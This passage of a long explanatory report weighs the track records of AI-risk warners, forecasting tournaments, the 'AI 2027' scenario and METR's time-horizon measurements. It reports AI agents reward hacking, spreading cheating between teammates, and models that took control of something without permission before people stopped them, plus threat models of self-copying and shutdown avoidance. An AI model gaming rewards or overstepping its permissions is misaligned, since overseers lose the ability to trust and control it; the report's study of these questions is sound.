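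Tests of single models may also miss cheating that spreads. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments with 20,111 AI agents. Agents that rarely cheated alone did so 94% of the time after seeing a teammate get away with it. On a new problem, 70% of agents that had seen a cheat accepted cheated again, compared with 32% of those that had seen an empty record. *Countdown-Code* (2026) found similar transfer in small models. After training in a simple setting that rewarded cheating, the models also cheated more on ordinary programming problems, and cheats made up 41% of one model's apparently successful solutions.

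Cawley (2026) covers the low cheating rates under the headline *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, which treats small failures as a sign of large ones. The evidence that cheating transfers between tasks gives this inference some support. But before reward hacking could cause a catastrophe, a model would have to cheat when far more was at stake, take control of something important to do so, and keep that control after people noticed. OpenAI's models went some way towards the first two in July, and nobody noticed for two months, but people eventually stopped them. A few months earlier, in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), METR had similarly judged that AI agents inside leading companies could plausibly start small operations without permission but could not make them hard to shut down. METR expected this to change quickly.

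"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" (2016) deserves credit for identifying reward hacking as an important problem early. That record makes warnings about reward hacking in stronger systems more believable, because the same mechanism would be at work. It is much weaker evidence about whether people would fail to stop such reward hacking.

### Attempts to bridge the two camps

By the late 2010s, researchers who studied AI's present harms and those who feared future catastrophe often worked separately and sometimes resented each other. In *Bridging near- and long-term concerns about AI* (2019), Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge called this division a mistake. They argued that the two sets of problems are connected, because work on making present systems reliable and habits of cooperation between countries could both help with more powerful systems later.

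In *Beyond Near- and Long-Term* (2020), Carina Prunkl and Jess Whittlestone objected to the labels because people who call an issue "long-term" may mean any of four things: that it involves more advanced AI, that its effects will last a long time, that it is uncertain, or that it is extreme. These do not always go together. Reward hacking is well documented in existing systems, yet its worst possible consequences are extreme. A biased lending program is neither advanced nor speculative, but its effects on a family's wealth could last for generations.

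Their scheme makes it easier to say what a disagreement is about, but it does not settle how much money or attention each problem should get. That became the main dispute in 2023, when people again began framing AI risk as catastrophic.

### The statements of 2023

In March 2023, a few months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, the Future of Life Institute published another open letter. Its signatories asked AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. They mentioned propaganda and lost jobs, but also asked whether humanity should risk losing control of civilisation. In May the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit organisation in San Francisco, published a one-sentence statement. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) quotes the statement, which began "Mitigating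 the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority". The signatories included the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, had preferred to avoid extreme scenarios seven years earlier.

Two other signatories, Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, had worked on neural networks, the technology behind today's AI, when many colleagues thought it a dead end. They shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest prize, for the results. This track record is evidence that they understand what neural networks can do. But Yann LeCun, who shared the prize for much the same work, thinks fears of extinction are misplaced, so a listener can't decide whom to believe from track records alone.

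Governments responded quickly, though no leading company paused. *Big bang, low bar* recounts that by the autumn the subject had reached the White House, 10 Downing Street and the European Parliament. In November, Britain held an AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, where 28 countries and the European Union signed a declaration that mentioned "serious, even catastrophic, harm". Britain and the United States each set up an AI safety institute.

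The statements clearly influenced what officials talked about, but ChatGPT would have made AI a political subject anyway, because it reached 100 million users in two months and any minister could try it. Governments also took the cheaper advice, since holding a summit and setting up an institute cost very little compared with stopping the most valuable work in the technology industry.

### Do warnings of catastrophe distract from present harms?

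The statements annoyed many people who worked on harms that AI was already causing. An editorial in *Nature*, to which *Big bang, low bar* replies, told readers to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday". In *Humanity in the Age of AI*, El Louadi (2025) argues at greater length that talk of superintelligence diverts money and official attention from job losses and the concentration of power in a few companies. He argues that this talk also allows those companies to present themselves as the only credible guardians of safety and escape other kinds of regulation, while the public comes to accept present harms as necessary to avoid a future apocalypse.

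Hoes and Gilardi tested the part of this charge about public attention. They recruited 10,800 people online for three experiments between February and June 2024. The first had 3,000 Americans, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans. One group read five news headlines, each with a short introduction, about AI as a threat to human existence. A second group read about immediate harms, a third read about benefits, and a control group read nothing. They had ChatGPT rewrite real news items in the style of the *New York Times* to keep the style the same across topics.

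Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes. In the later experiments, they also rated how likely each outcome was within ten years and how much it would matter. Reading headlines about existential threats raised participants' ratings of how capable AI was of causing a catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. Whichever headlines they had read, participants thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than catastrophes, and more likely to do so.

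One result supported the critics. In the second experiment, people who had read the existential headlines rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. However, the researchers had preregistered 69 hypotheses, and if all 69 effects were absent, three or four would look statistically significant by chance. After correction for the number of tests, the result narrowly missed the usual threshold for significance, and there was no such drop in the third and largest experiment.

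Reading five alarming headlines does not seem to make people worry less about bias or lost jobs, at least for the next few minutes. The experiments cannot show what years of such coverage would do. Hoes and Gilardi also did not vary who gave the warning, so their results do not show whether the same headlines would persuade more readers if they came from someone with a good record.

Critics can also reply that public attention is not the only resource at stake. People can worry about two risks at once, but research funding and parliamentary time are limited. El Louadi is mostly concerned with resources like these, which a survey of newspaper readers does not measure. Testing for an effect on them would require comparing budgets, staff and legislation before and after 2023, and separating the effect of the warnings from that of ChatGPT. Without that work, the strong version of the distraction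 charge, which concerns these resources, remains plausible but unproven, while the version about public concern looks weak.

### Have AI safety organisations cried wolf?

Another complaint is that people who warn about AI have already raised false alarms. The best example is GPT-2, an early language model. OpenAI held back the full version in February 2019 because people might use it to produce fake news and spam, then released it that November, having seen no strong evidence of misuse. This was a mild false alarm, since OpenAI had presented the danger as a possibility and the delay as an experiment. But GPT-2 now looks feeble, and opponents of regulation still cite the episode.

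Most of the other supposed false alarms were not forecasts. The pause letter and the extinction statement gave no date for a disaster. People can want rules for a powerful model without predicting that it will kill anyone, just as a city can require fire escapes without predicting a fire. Hinton did give a time range in 2023, when he said that AI might surpass human intelligence in 5 to 20 years, but nobody can say until 2043 that he expected it too soon.

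Years without a catastrophe count against a warning, but how much depends on what the forecaster said. Suppose one forecaster gives a 50% chance of an AI catastrophe within 20 years, spread evenly over the period, and another gives almost none. The first forecast implies a 92.5% chance of three years without a catastrophe, and the second nearly 100%. A listener who initially thought the two forecasters equally likely to be right should still give the first about a 48% chance of being right after three such years. If the first had given a 50% chance of catastrophe within three years, that figure would drop to 33%.

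People who warn of an AI catastrophe without giving a date lose little credibility when nothing happens, but they don't build a track record either. They could build one without having to predict the catastrophe itself by predicting early signs of it, as Amodei and colleagues did when they predicted that reward hacking would become more common.

In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good suggested that a sufficiently intelligent machine could design a better one, and that this process could repeat and accelerate. El Louadi argues that we should doubt this will happen because nobody has seen it in sixty years. But for most of that time no computer could have begun the process, so we would have seen nothing whether Good was right or wrong. Similarly, the ozone layer seemed unaffected by rising chlorine for decades. El Louadi also wrote in November 2025 that nobody had observed AI with strategic awareness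 of its own, but the Hugging Face attack has made that claim much harder to defend.

### From safety to security

In February 2025 the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. It said the institute would concentrate on threats such as cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons and crime, and would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. In June the US Commerce Department renamed its own AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, complained of censorship and regulation "under the guise of national security". The department told the centre to focus on demonstrable risks, such as those in cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons.

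Neither camp in the earlier quarrel got what it wanted. The British institute stopped making bias a priority, although bias is among the best documented harms of AI. Extinction did not feature in either announcement, although the British institute continued to study loss of control. Both governments preferred to focus on dangers that were serious, familiar to security officials and at least partly testable. For example, an institute can test whether a model can break into a computer network, even if it cannot predict whether anyone will use the model to start a war.

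Politics explains the timing of that preference better than the verifiability of the problems does. Donald Trump had returned to office in January 2025 promising less regulation, and the British government wanted AI investment and good relations with Washington. Neither government justified the change by saying that the institutes' tests had been inaccurate.

The institutes also draw little on the IPCC's example. They are government laboratories that test models themselves, so they are building a record others can check, including results on hacking and how well safeguards work.

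### Two assessments on the IPCC's model

The governments at Bletchley wanted a scientific assessment as well. The first *International AI Safety Report*, the work of 96 experts led by Bengio, appeared in January 2025. Like the IPCC's reports, it assessed published research and left policy recommendations to governments. Governments nominated advisers but did not approve the text line by line. The report described experts as divided on loss of control, with some thinking it implausible and others likely. An update followed in October 2025, much sooner than the IPCC would have published one, and a second full report came out in February 2026.

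The United Nations (UN) General Assembly established a more permanent body, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, in August 2025 and appointed its 40 members the following February. Euronews' *UN creates first global AI safety panel* (2026) reports that 117 countries voted in favour, including Russia and China, while the United States and Paraguay voted against. The panel had not published anything by then, so the United States cannot have been objecting to its record. Minkara, of the UN's information centre in Washington, says that members will serve three-year terms and report annually. UN News (2026) describes their role as "scientific rather than regulatory".

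In July 2026 the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) published a preliminary report, which borrows the IPCC's promise to be "policy-relevant but not policy-prescriptive". The report covers present and catastrophic dangers together, an approach Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh would presumably support. Its summary ranges from sexual deepfakes and deaths linked to chatbots to the lack of reliable ways to control highly autonomous systems.

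The panel left out government approval of the text, the part of the IPCC's design that binds governments most closely. The panel's members serve as individuals and had full discretion over the text, and no member has to endorse every point. This lets them work quickly and prevents a government from softening a sentence it dislikes. But it also leaves governments free to ignore the result, as they were with the small advisory group that came before the IPCC.

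The panel also overlaps with the International AI Safety Report. Bengio leads the report, co-chairs the panel and signed both statements in 2023. The panel and the report both describe an "evidence dilemma", in which governments need evidence before they act but may get it too late. Readers should not count their agreement as two independent judgements.

It is also hard for the panel's co-chairs to speak in public without recommending anything. In the United Nations (2026) press release, Bengio says science cannot guarantee that AI will not cause catastrophic harm as its capabilities grow. That is a claim about what scientists know, and it is true of many technologies. His co-chair, the journalist Maria Ressa, says the risks to societies, security and "our species" are too high. She may be right, but deciding how much risk is too much depends on values as well as evidence, and the panel's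 mandate leaves that decision to governments.

Neither body has much of a record yet. They mainly summarise other people's findings, and claims that AI "may" lead to catastrophe cannot turn out to be wrong. The UN panel did repeat one finding that readers can track, which is that the length of certain software tasks AI can complete has doubled every four to seven months. The panel expects AI agents to soon finish work that takes a human programmer days or weeks if the trend continues. Its first full report is due in 2027, when readers will be able to check whether the trend has held.

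## AI forecasters: does short-range accuracy support long-range warnings?

Unlike most people who warn about AI, forecasters attach dates and probabilities to their claims, which lets others score their accuracy. Some of them estimate the chance that AI will wipe out humanity this century. If the most accurate short-term forecasters agreed about that danger, a legislator would have some reason to side with them. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, an American non-profit, ran a tournament partly to find out whether they agreed.

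### The tournament of 2022

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022 and had 169 participants. Eighty-nine were superforecasters, people who had been highly accurate in earlier tournaments, mostly on political and economic questions that resolved within a year or two. The other 80 were experts, including specialists in AI, nuclear weapons and disease.

Participants went through four stages, writing forecasts and the reasons for them and then revising both in teams. The organisers wanted to reward accuracy but could not wait until 2100, so they used *reciprocal scoring* for questions that resolve after 2030. Each participant also predicted what the other superforecasters and experts would say, and the closest guesses scored best, as Hadshar describes in a summary written with the institute. The organisers also gave prizes for good written reasons, because they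 wanted each side to try to persuade the other.

| Median forecast for 2100 | Superforecasters (88) | AI experts (about 30) |
|---|---|---|
| AI kills more than 10% of humanity within five years | 2.13% | 12% |
| AI leaves fewer than 5,000 people alive | 0.38% | 3% |

People who did well at reciprocal scoring, which rewards knowing what other people think, gave lower estimates. The top fifth of the AI experts, only five people, put the chance of extinction from AI at 0.24%. But knowing what others think is a guide to the truth only if they are roughly right. The superforecasters also outdid the experts only when predicting other superforecasters' answers, not the experts' answers. They are a fairly small social group who have spent a lot of time discussing forecasts together.

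The experts were also an unrepresentative sample. Commenters on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* pointed out that 51% of the experts had dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. About 42% of the experts had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, which has worried about AI for years, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. Experts who didn't take the subject seriously probably wouldn't have spent a summer on it.

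Another reader pointed out that when the institute asked members of the public to estimate the risk of extinction as odds ("1 in so many") instead of percentages, their estimates fell by a factor of about a million. One of the institute's staff replied that the size of the effect had surprised the team, but that it had probably affected the tournament's participants less. That seems likely, though nobody had tested it. The effect is a good reason not to treat the difference between 0.38% and 3% as a precise measurement.

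Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, report that neither side changed the other's views much in four months of discussion, despite the incentives. They suggest that people look for evidence that confirms their views when there is little risk of an outcome embarrassing them. In support, they note that the participants most worried about AI gave extreme forecasts for the long range but not for the short range, and overestimated how worried other people were. The difference between their short-range and long-range forecasts is weaker evidence than it seems, because someone who expects AI to become dangerous in the 2040s would also give ordinary forecasts for 2024.

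Some participants gave more mundane explanations. One had spent about 90 minutes on a single forecast about pandemics, then waited more than a week for comments and had forgotten the details by the time they came. Another had often changed people's minds in conversation but could not remember doing so in a comment thread. The tournament's format may therefore have affected the results as much as the arguments did.

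### Scoring the first 38 questions

The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* covers the 38 of the tournament's 172 questions whose answers were known by 2025. Superforecasters and experts answering questions in their own field were about equally accurate. The most and least accurate groups differed by only 0.18 standard deviations, which could easily be chance. Superforecasters and experts both did far better than a sample of educated members of the public, but individual forecasters did no better than a rule that assumed nothing would change or one that extended the current trend.

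Both groups expected AI to progress more slowly than it did, and the superforecasters were further out.

| What happened | Probability from superforecasters | Probability from AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| AI's score on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| AI's score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| AI's score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
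| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

These four outcomes favour the experts by somewhere between about 2.5 to 1 and 65 to 1, probably nearer the lower figure. The higher figure comes from multiplying the ratios for the four outcomes, which would be right if they were independent. But all four depended on how fast language models improved in the same three years, so someone who misjudged that would have missed all four. Treating them as a single event, with the average probabilities of 24.6% and 9.7%, gives the lower figure.

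In climate technology, by contrast, both groups expected too much progress, and the experts were further off than the superforecasters. Experts predicted that hydrogen made with renewable electricity would cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024 and superforecasters predicted $4.50, but it actually cost $7.50. Both groups also greatly overestimated how much carbon dioxide machines would capture from the air, the experts by more. One possible reading is that specialists tend to expect rapid progress in their own field, and AI happened to be the field where it occurred.

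The institute then compared each participant's accuracy with their estimates of long-range risk. The correlations for AI and the other dangers were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant.

### What a correlation near zero can show

Comparing accurate forecasters with the rest can test whether skill transfers to long-range questions before those forecasts resolve in 2100. If skill carries over to distant dangers, as the worked example assumed for its sound source, accurate forecasters should be more worried than the rest if the danger is real, and less worried if it isn't. In the tournament they were neither more nor less worried, which is some evidence against transfer whichever side is right about AI.

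It is weak evidence, though, partly because there were only 38 questions and many were easy. The easy ones were about unlikely events that did not happen or quantities that change slowly. A question that nearly everyone gets right does little to separate good forecasters from lucky ones. If luck accounted for 70% of the variation in participants' scores, a true correlation of 0.3 between skill and worry would show up as about 0.16, which is too small to distinguish from zero when only roughly 120 people answered the question on AI extinction.

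Another problem is that almost everyone in the tournament was a capable forecaster, so the results can't show whether capable forecasters judge distant risks better than careless ones do. Similarly, height may have little to do with who scores most among professional basketball players, even though it strongly affects who becomes a professional. The questions also covered bioweapons, hydrogen and nuclear arsenals, and someone could forecast those poorly but still understand AI well.

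A second survey avoids this last problem, because its questions were all about AI. Epoch AI, a research group, analysed the forecasts that 421 people made for the end of 2025. Some forecasts of test scores were very close. For FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, the median forecast of the best score was 40%, and the actual best was 40.7%. Forecasts of the combined annual revenue of three AI companies were much too low ($16 billion against an actual $30.4 billion). People who expected machines to outperform humans at every task by 2030 were only slightly less accurate than those who expected it later, and the difference could be chance.

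So people who were right about AI in 2025 did not tend toward any particular view of when AI will overtake people. But this survey's participants were also a narrow group. Most came through a newsletter on AI progress, and three-quarters of them gave more than a 10% chance that such AI would lead to something like human extinction.

Forecasters who cite their accuracy about last year as a reason to trust their predictions about 2100 are relying on a link that two attempts have failed to find. This applies equally to superforecasters who think the danger is tiny and experts who think it is large. Neither result shows that short-range accuracy is worthless.

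### Looking for a question that would settle it

If past scores can't decide between the two sides, a future event might. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* reports a follow-up that the Forecasting Research Institute ran with 22 people in April and May 2023. Eleven were sceptics, nine of them superforecasters. The other 11 were experts worried about AI, recommended by effective altruists, including staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project. The institute asked participants to find *cruxes*, questions that would mostly resolve by 2030 and whose answers would change their minds about an AI catastrophe by 2100.

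Both sides took the exercise seriously. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on it and the median worried expert 31, and each side could summarise the other's arguments well. By the end, the sceptics had moved from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the worried experts from 25% to 20%. Six of the worried experts had lowered their estimates, but three of those said they did so because politicians and the public had started to take notice of AI after GPT-4 appeared, not because of anything they had heard from the sceptics.

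One of the best cruxes was whether METR or a similar group would find that AI had developed dangerous abilities, such as copying itself without help and avoiding shutdown. The institute calculated that learning the answer would, on average, narrow the gap between a typical pair of opponents by about 5%, from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5.

The small figure is less surprising given how a forecaster treats a crux. The institute gives the example of a worried participant who puts the danger at 25% and thinks some reassuring event has a 20% chance of happening. If it happens, the estimate falls to 6.2%. If it doesn't, the estimate rises to 29.7%. The average of the two, weighted by how likely each is, must equal 25%, or the participant should change the estimate now. So an answer can change someone's estimate a lot only if it surprises them, and each side expects not to be surprised. If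 opponents could name a single question that would probably settle their dispute, they would already be close to agreement.

The sceptics and the worried experts started from different premises, neither of which can be scored as a forecast. The sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly. They tended to distrust arguments with many steps and wanted real evidence of dangerous abilities, which they would take seriously. The worried experts started from the fact that the arrival of a more intelligent species has often been fatal for less intelligent ones, as it was for large mammals on most continents.

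The two sides agreed on more than a reader would guess from their headline numbers. Both thought it about 90% likely that AI would exceed human performance in nearly all economically relevant kinds of thinking by 2100. The sceptics gave a 30% chance that AI would do severe harm to humanity within the next thousand years, and the worried experts gave 40%. But the worried experts expected AI to take over from humans as the main force shaping the future in 2045, while the sceptics expected this in 2450. A good record on questions that resolve in two years does little to help someone choose between those dates.

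### The essay that came true

Groups of forecasters may be hard to tell apart, but Daniel Kokotajlo's individual record on AI stands out. In August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT, he published "What 2026 Looks Like", a year-by-year story about the next five years of AI. He later worked at OpenAI, left in 2024, and founded the AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group. Collier (2026) went through the 2021 story with him in *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*.

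| Year in the essay | What it predicted | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Great excitement, and revenue that covers training costs of over $100 million | Broadly right |
| 2024 | A fight between the US and China over chips | Right, but it began in 2022 |
| 2024 | The chip shortage eases | It got worse |
| 2024 to 2026 | Floods of AI propaganda, with political camps on separate technologies | Mostly did not happen |
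| 2025 | Models improve by running for longer and working in organised groups, more than by growing | Broadly right |
| 2026 | AI assistants arrive, and hundreds of millions of people talk to chatbots | Right, but too low |

Luck alone is a poor explanation for Kokotajlo's accuracy. He forecast that text predictors would become chatbots, then models that write notes to themselves before answering, then agents that act on their own. He got the order and the rough dates right when few people expected any of it. He says he reasoned about the obvious next step at each point and was lucky to get the exact years right. Neither he nor Collier can remove the selection effect, though, because many people wrote about the future of AI in 2021 and magazines don't interview the ones whose forecasts were wrong.

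The pattern of the misses matters more than their number. Kokotajlo predicted what the technology would be able to do very well, but was much less accurate about its effects on society. His biggest mistake was a fairly detailed warning of harm from propaganda. He told Collier he was probably wrong about it, but also that the propaganda might be exactly as big as he had said without anyone realising. That is possible, but a forecaster who could always use that defence would never have to record a miss.

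Collier, who describes herself as a sensible moderate by instinct, asked how much the essay should persuade her of his later, more frightening forecasts. He replied, "Certainly not zero, but not infinite either", and added that the later scenario was in some ways harder to get right because it involves more technological changes in fewer years.

### Grading "AI 2027"

Kokotajlo and his colleagues published the later scenario, "AI 2027", in April 2025. In it, AI takes over programming and then AI research, and by the end of 2027 superhuman systems are capable of taking control from humanity. The group included many numbers so that people could check them.

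In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) made the first check of their own scenario in February 2026. For each numerical prediction, they estimated how fast progress had been relative to the scenario. If a quantity was predicted to double in 12 months but took 18, for example, its pace was 67%. They estimated that progress overall was at about 65% of the predicted pace, and judged most of the qualitative predictions to be on track. The best score on a test of software repairs was 74.5% in mid-2025, compared with a predicted 85%. OpenAI's revenue was slightly ahead of the scenario, and its valuation was a few months behind.

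The pace of progress so far can also be used to correct the scenario's later dates. In the scenario, AI fully automates programming around the start of 2027, about 21 months after publication. At 65% of the scenario's pace, that would take 32 months, until the end of 2027. Lifland and Kokotajlo moved the date to mid-2028 because they expected growth in computing power and staff to slow.

By July, with more data, they thought the figure was more like 75%. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) gave a range of 70% to 90%.

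The forecasters graded their own work, and these figures depend on several choices they made. In February, averaging by category gave 58% to 66%, while averaging over individual predictions gave 75% or 84%, depending on the kind of average. They preferred the categories and so reported the less flattering result. One graph in the original scenario also contained an error. AI's ability to do long programming tasks was growing at 66% of the pace shown by the published line, but at 104% of the pace shown by the line they had meant to draw. In August they removed the predictions for mid-2025 test scores and late-2025 computing power. Dropping old targets is arguably reasonable once newer data exist, but one of those targets was the software test, a clear miss, so part of the rise since February may come from the change in the list.

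The forecasters were open about all this, and about individual mistakes that an average would hide. Their scenario said the Chinese government would merge the country's AI projects into one by mid-2026, but it had not. Their largest numerical error was in how many Americans would name technology as the country's most important problem. Again, they were roughly right about the technology but wrong about how people and governments would respond.

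A score of 75% is good for a scenario that many readers took for science fiction, but it covers only the scenario's early predictions. The pace of progress on tests and revenue can't show whether later systems will seek power or whether anyone will manage to stop them, and the scenario's warning depends on both.

### What the record bought

*The New York Times* covered the scenario when it came out, and in May 2025 Vice President JD Vance told one of the paper's columnists that he had read it. Kokotajlo has since testified to the US Senate. Few research groups of three or five people get this much attention in their first years.

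"AI 2027" reached a wide audience before anybody could have graded it, so its own accuracy cannot explain its reach. Kokotajlo's 2021 essay had already come largely true, and people who recommended the scenario often mentioned it. But he was also a former OpenAI employee who had left in a public dispute with the company, and Scott Alexander, a blogger with a large following, had rewritten the scenario to make it more readable. After ChatGPT, politicians were also looking for somebody to tell them what came next. Kokotajlo's record made him harder to dismiss, but a forecaster with the same record and a dull report would probably have reached far fewer people.

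Collier is the clearest example of someone whose mind was changed by Kokotajlo's record. She still found parts of "AI 2027" implausible, but it frightened her more after she reread his 2021 essay. This shows an effect on the beliefs of one well-informed reader. It is much harder to find a government decision made because his 2021 forecasts were right.

### 2027 or 2050?

The AI Futures Project has repeatedly revised its forecasts, mostly towards earlier dates. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, April 2026) moved Kokotajlo's median date for the automation of programming from late 2029 to mid-2028. By August his median was November 2027, while his colleague Eli Lifland's was January 2030.

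The biggest change came on 10 November, when Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) announced in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that they all now expected AI that could replace the best human AI researchers to arrive in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slowed down. Their main evidence was METR's estimate that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as before, and that perhaps 80% of the acceleration came from AI itself.

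Nine days later Defense One, a defence news site, published Croxton (2026), *‘I was seriously wrong’*, whose headline adds that experts say superintelligent AI may arrive as soon as next year. The headline omits how widely experts disagree. In June, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) had given very different dates.

| Who and when | Milestone | Forecast |
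|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project, November 2026 | AI that can replace the best human AI researchers | Likely in 2027 |
| AI Futures Project, November 2026 | AI better than top experts at virtually all tasks | 35% to 65% before 2028 |
| Institute's experts, April to May 2026 | AI better than 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical job | Median 2050, if it comes this century |
| Institute's superforecasters, April to May 2026 | The same | Median 2047, if it comes this century |

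Differences in the questions explain some of the twenty-year gap, but not all of it. The institute's panel had to forecast when most of its own members would agree that such an AI existed, was on sale and cost no more than five times as much as a human worker. The AI Futures Project assumes that nobody deliberately slows AI progress. The panel also answered half a year earlier. But beating top experts is a higher bar than beating the 90th percentile, and that difference makes the disagreement look smaller than it is.

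The panel's short-range record gives a reason to distrust its later dates. In the same survey, the median expert predicted that by the end of 2026 the best model would complete tasks of 3.4 hours with 80% reliability, on METR's measure. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR reported a model at 3.1 hours, so most of the progress the panel had expected over eight months came in under three weeks.

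The AI Futures Project also has an awkward miss. In August, even the most aggressive version of its model gave less than a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up progress this much by November. Since this seems to have happened anyway, either the model or the measurement is wrong. If METR would report such a speed-up 80% of the time when it was real and 10% of the time when it was not, someone who began at 4% should have ended at about 25%. Lifland and his colleagues updated much further because they concluded that the model was at fault and because other evidence also suggested a speed-up, including Anthropic's figures on how much of its research AI now does. They may well be right. But the forecast depends on METR's estimate, which METR itself called uncertain, saying that anything from 1.3 to 3 times the old rate would be unsurprising. The group also used the announcement to call for an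 industry-wide pause, which gives sceptics the usual reason to discount it.

This dispute will be settled before 2100. Suppose one forecaster gives a 50% chance of expert-beating AI before 2028, another gives 3%, and a listener finds them equally credible. If such AI arrives by then, the listener should be about 94% confident in the first forecaster. If it doesn't, that confidence should fall only to 34%, because the first forecaster also gave a 50% chance that it wouldn't arrive. A miss would therefore hurt the AI Futures Project's credibility less than a hit would help it, though people who dislike its conclusions will probably disagree.

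### Whose record counts on AI?

In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Benjamin Todd (2026), a longtime writer on AI safety careers, compares the main groups of forecasters over the previous 18 months. He finds that superforecasters and the general public were the least accurate, always expecting slower progress than occurred. AI experts did better but also underestimated the speed of progress. Company leaders slightly overestimated it, and what they promised in six months tended to take between six and 18. Todd ranks "AI 2027" among the most accurate forecasts.

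Todd's examples include his own forecast that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030, which was bolder than most people's. AI reached 94% in September 2026. He also cites superforecasters, who expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have a combined annual revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026. The companies passed $100 billion in July. In December 2024, the median answer from more than 1,000 AI researchers was that AI would not solve a famous open problem in mathematics until about 2054. In September 2026, OpenAI published an AI system's solution to one, the Navier–Stokes problem about the motion of fluids. Todd had given AI a 7% chance of solving such a problem by the end of 2027.

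This is a serious argument for listening to Kokotajlo before the superforecasters on how fast AI will improve, though it is not quite as strong as the list of examples suggests. The verdict on "AI 2027" relies on the range of 70% to 90%, which is a self-assessment. All the comparisons also come from one period of unusually fast progress, when anyone who habitually expects rapid change will look wise. Similarly, anyone who extended the temperature trend in 1990 would have seemed to understand the climate. The same habit produced poor forecasts about hydrogen. If the forecasters who expect fast progress also correctly predicted a slowdown in AI, that would help separate judgement from habit, but there has not yet been a slowdown to predict.

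Superforecasters' views of AI have also changed since 2022, so their mistakes from that time reveal less about how they see it now. In 2022 they expected slower progress than the experts did. By the spring of 2026, the institute's superforecasters expected AI to manage eight-hour programming tasks with 80% reliability by 2028, two years earlier than its experts did.

Accurate forecasts of the speed of AI progress would leave most of the disagreement about its danger unresolved. After the 2022 tournament, the organisers asked participants to assume that AI able to do any human job would exist by 2070. The superforecasters' median estimate of the probability of human extinction by 2100 rose from 0.225% to 1%, and the AI experts' rose from 2% to 6%, so the experts' estimate was six times the superforecasters' even when both groups assumed the same timeline.

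## AI evaluators: from measuring models to advising legislators

Both the AI Futures Project and the UN's scientific panel rely on METR's measurements for their claims about the speed of AI progress. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) is best known for a graph, but it grew out of a research group that worried about advanced AI, and it has always done more than measure. One aim given in METR's *Progress Report* (2025) is to assess the near-term, industry-wide risk that people lose control of the most advanced systems.

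### How METR computes a time horizon

The graph shows each model's time horizon. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the calculation uses more than a hundred automatically scored tasks, mostly in programming, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt most of them and uses the geometric mean of the successful times as the task's length. If three people finish a task in one, two and four hours, it counts as a two-hour task. Each model then tries every task six times, and METR fits a logistic curve to estimate its chance of success at each task length. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which that chance is 50%.

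Suppose the curve gives a model even odds on a two-hour task, and each doubling of the length halves its odds.

| Time the task takes a human | Odds of success | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| 30 minutes | 4 to 1 | 80% |
| 1 hour | 2 to 1 | 67% |
| 2 hours | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| 4 hours | 1 to 2 | 33% |
| 8 hours | 1 to 4 | 20% |

This model's 50% horizon is two hours, but it succeeds four times in five only on half-hour tasks. The horizon measures how long tasks take people, and models usually finish several times faster. The people timed were new to the task, so someone who already knows the code would often be quicker.

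*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), which introduced the measure, gave OpenAI's o3 a horizon of about 110 minutes and found that horizons had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019. METR published a new version of the graph on 20 November 2026, with longer tasks. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, gives the main results: OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and horizons now double about every 3.6 months. Going from 110 minutes to 40 hours takes about four and a half doublings. At the old rate that would have needed 31 months, but METR published the two figures 19 months apart. (It changed its tasks in between, so the comparison is rough.)

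### Where the measurement is weak

In May 2026 METR warned that horizons above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it then had. If a model completes most of the longest tasks in the set, the length at which it would fail half the time is beyond them, so METR has to extend the curve past its data. The new tasks help, but METR doesn't seem to think they solve the problem. The full title of the November update, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), adds that measuring them is becoming more difficult.

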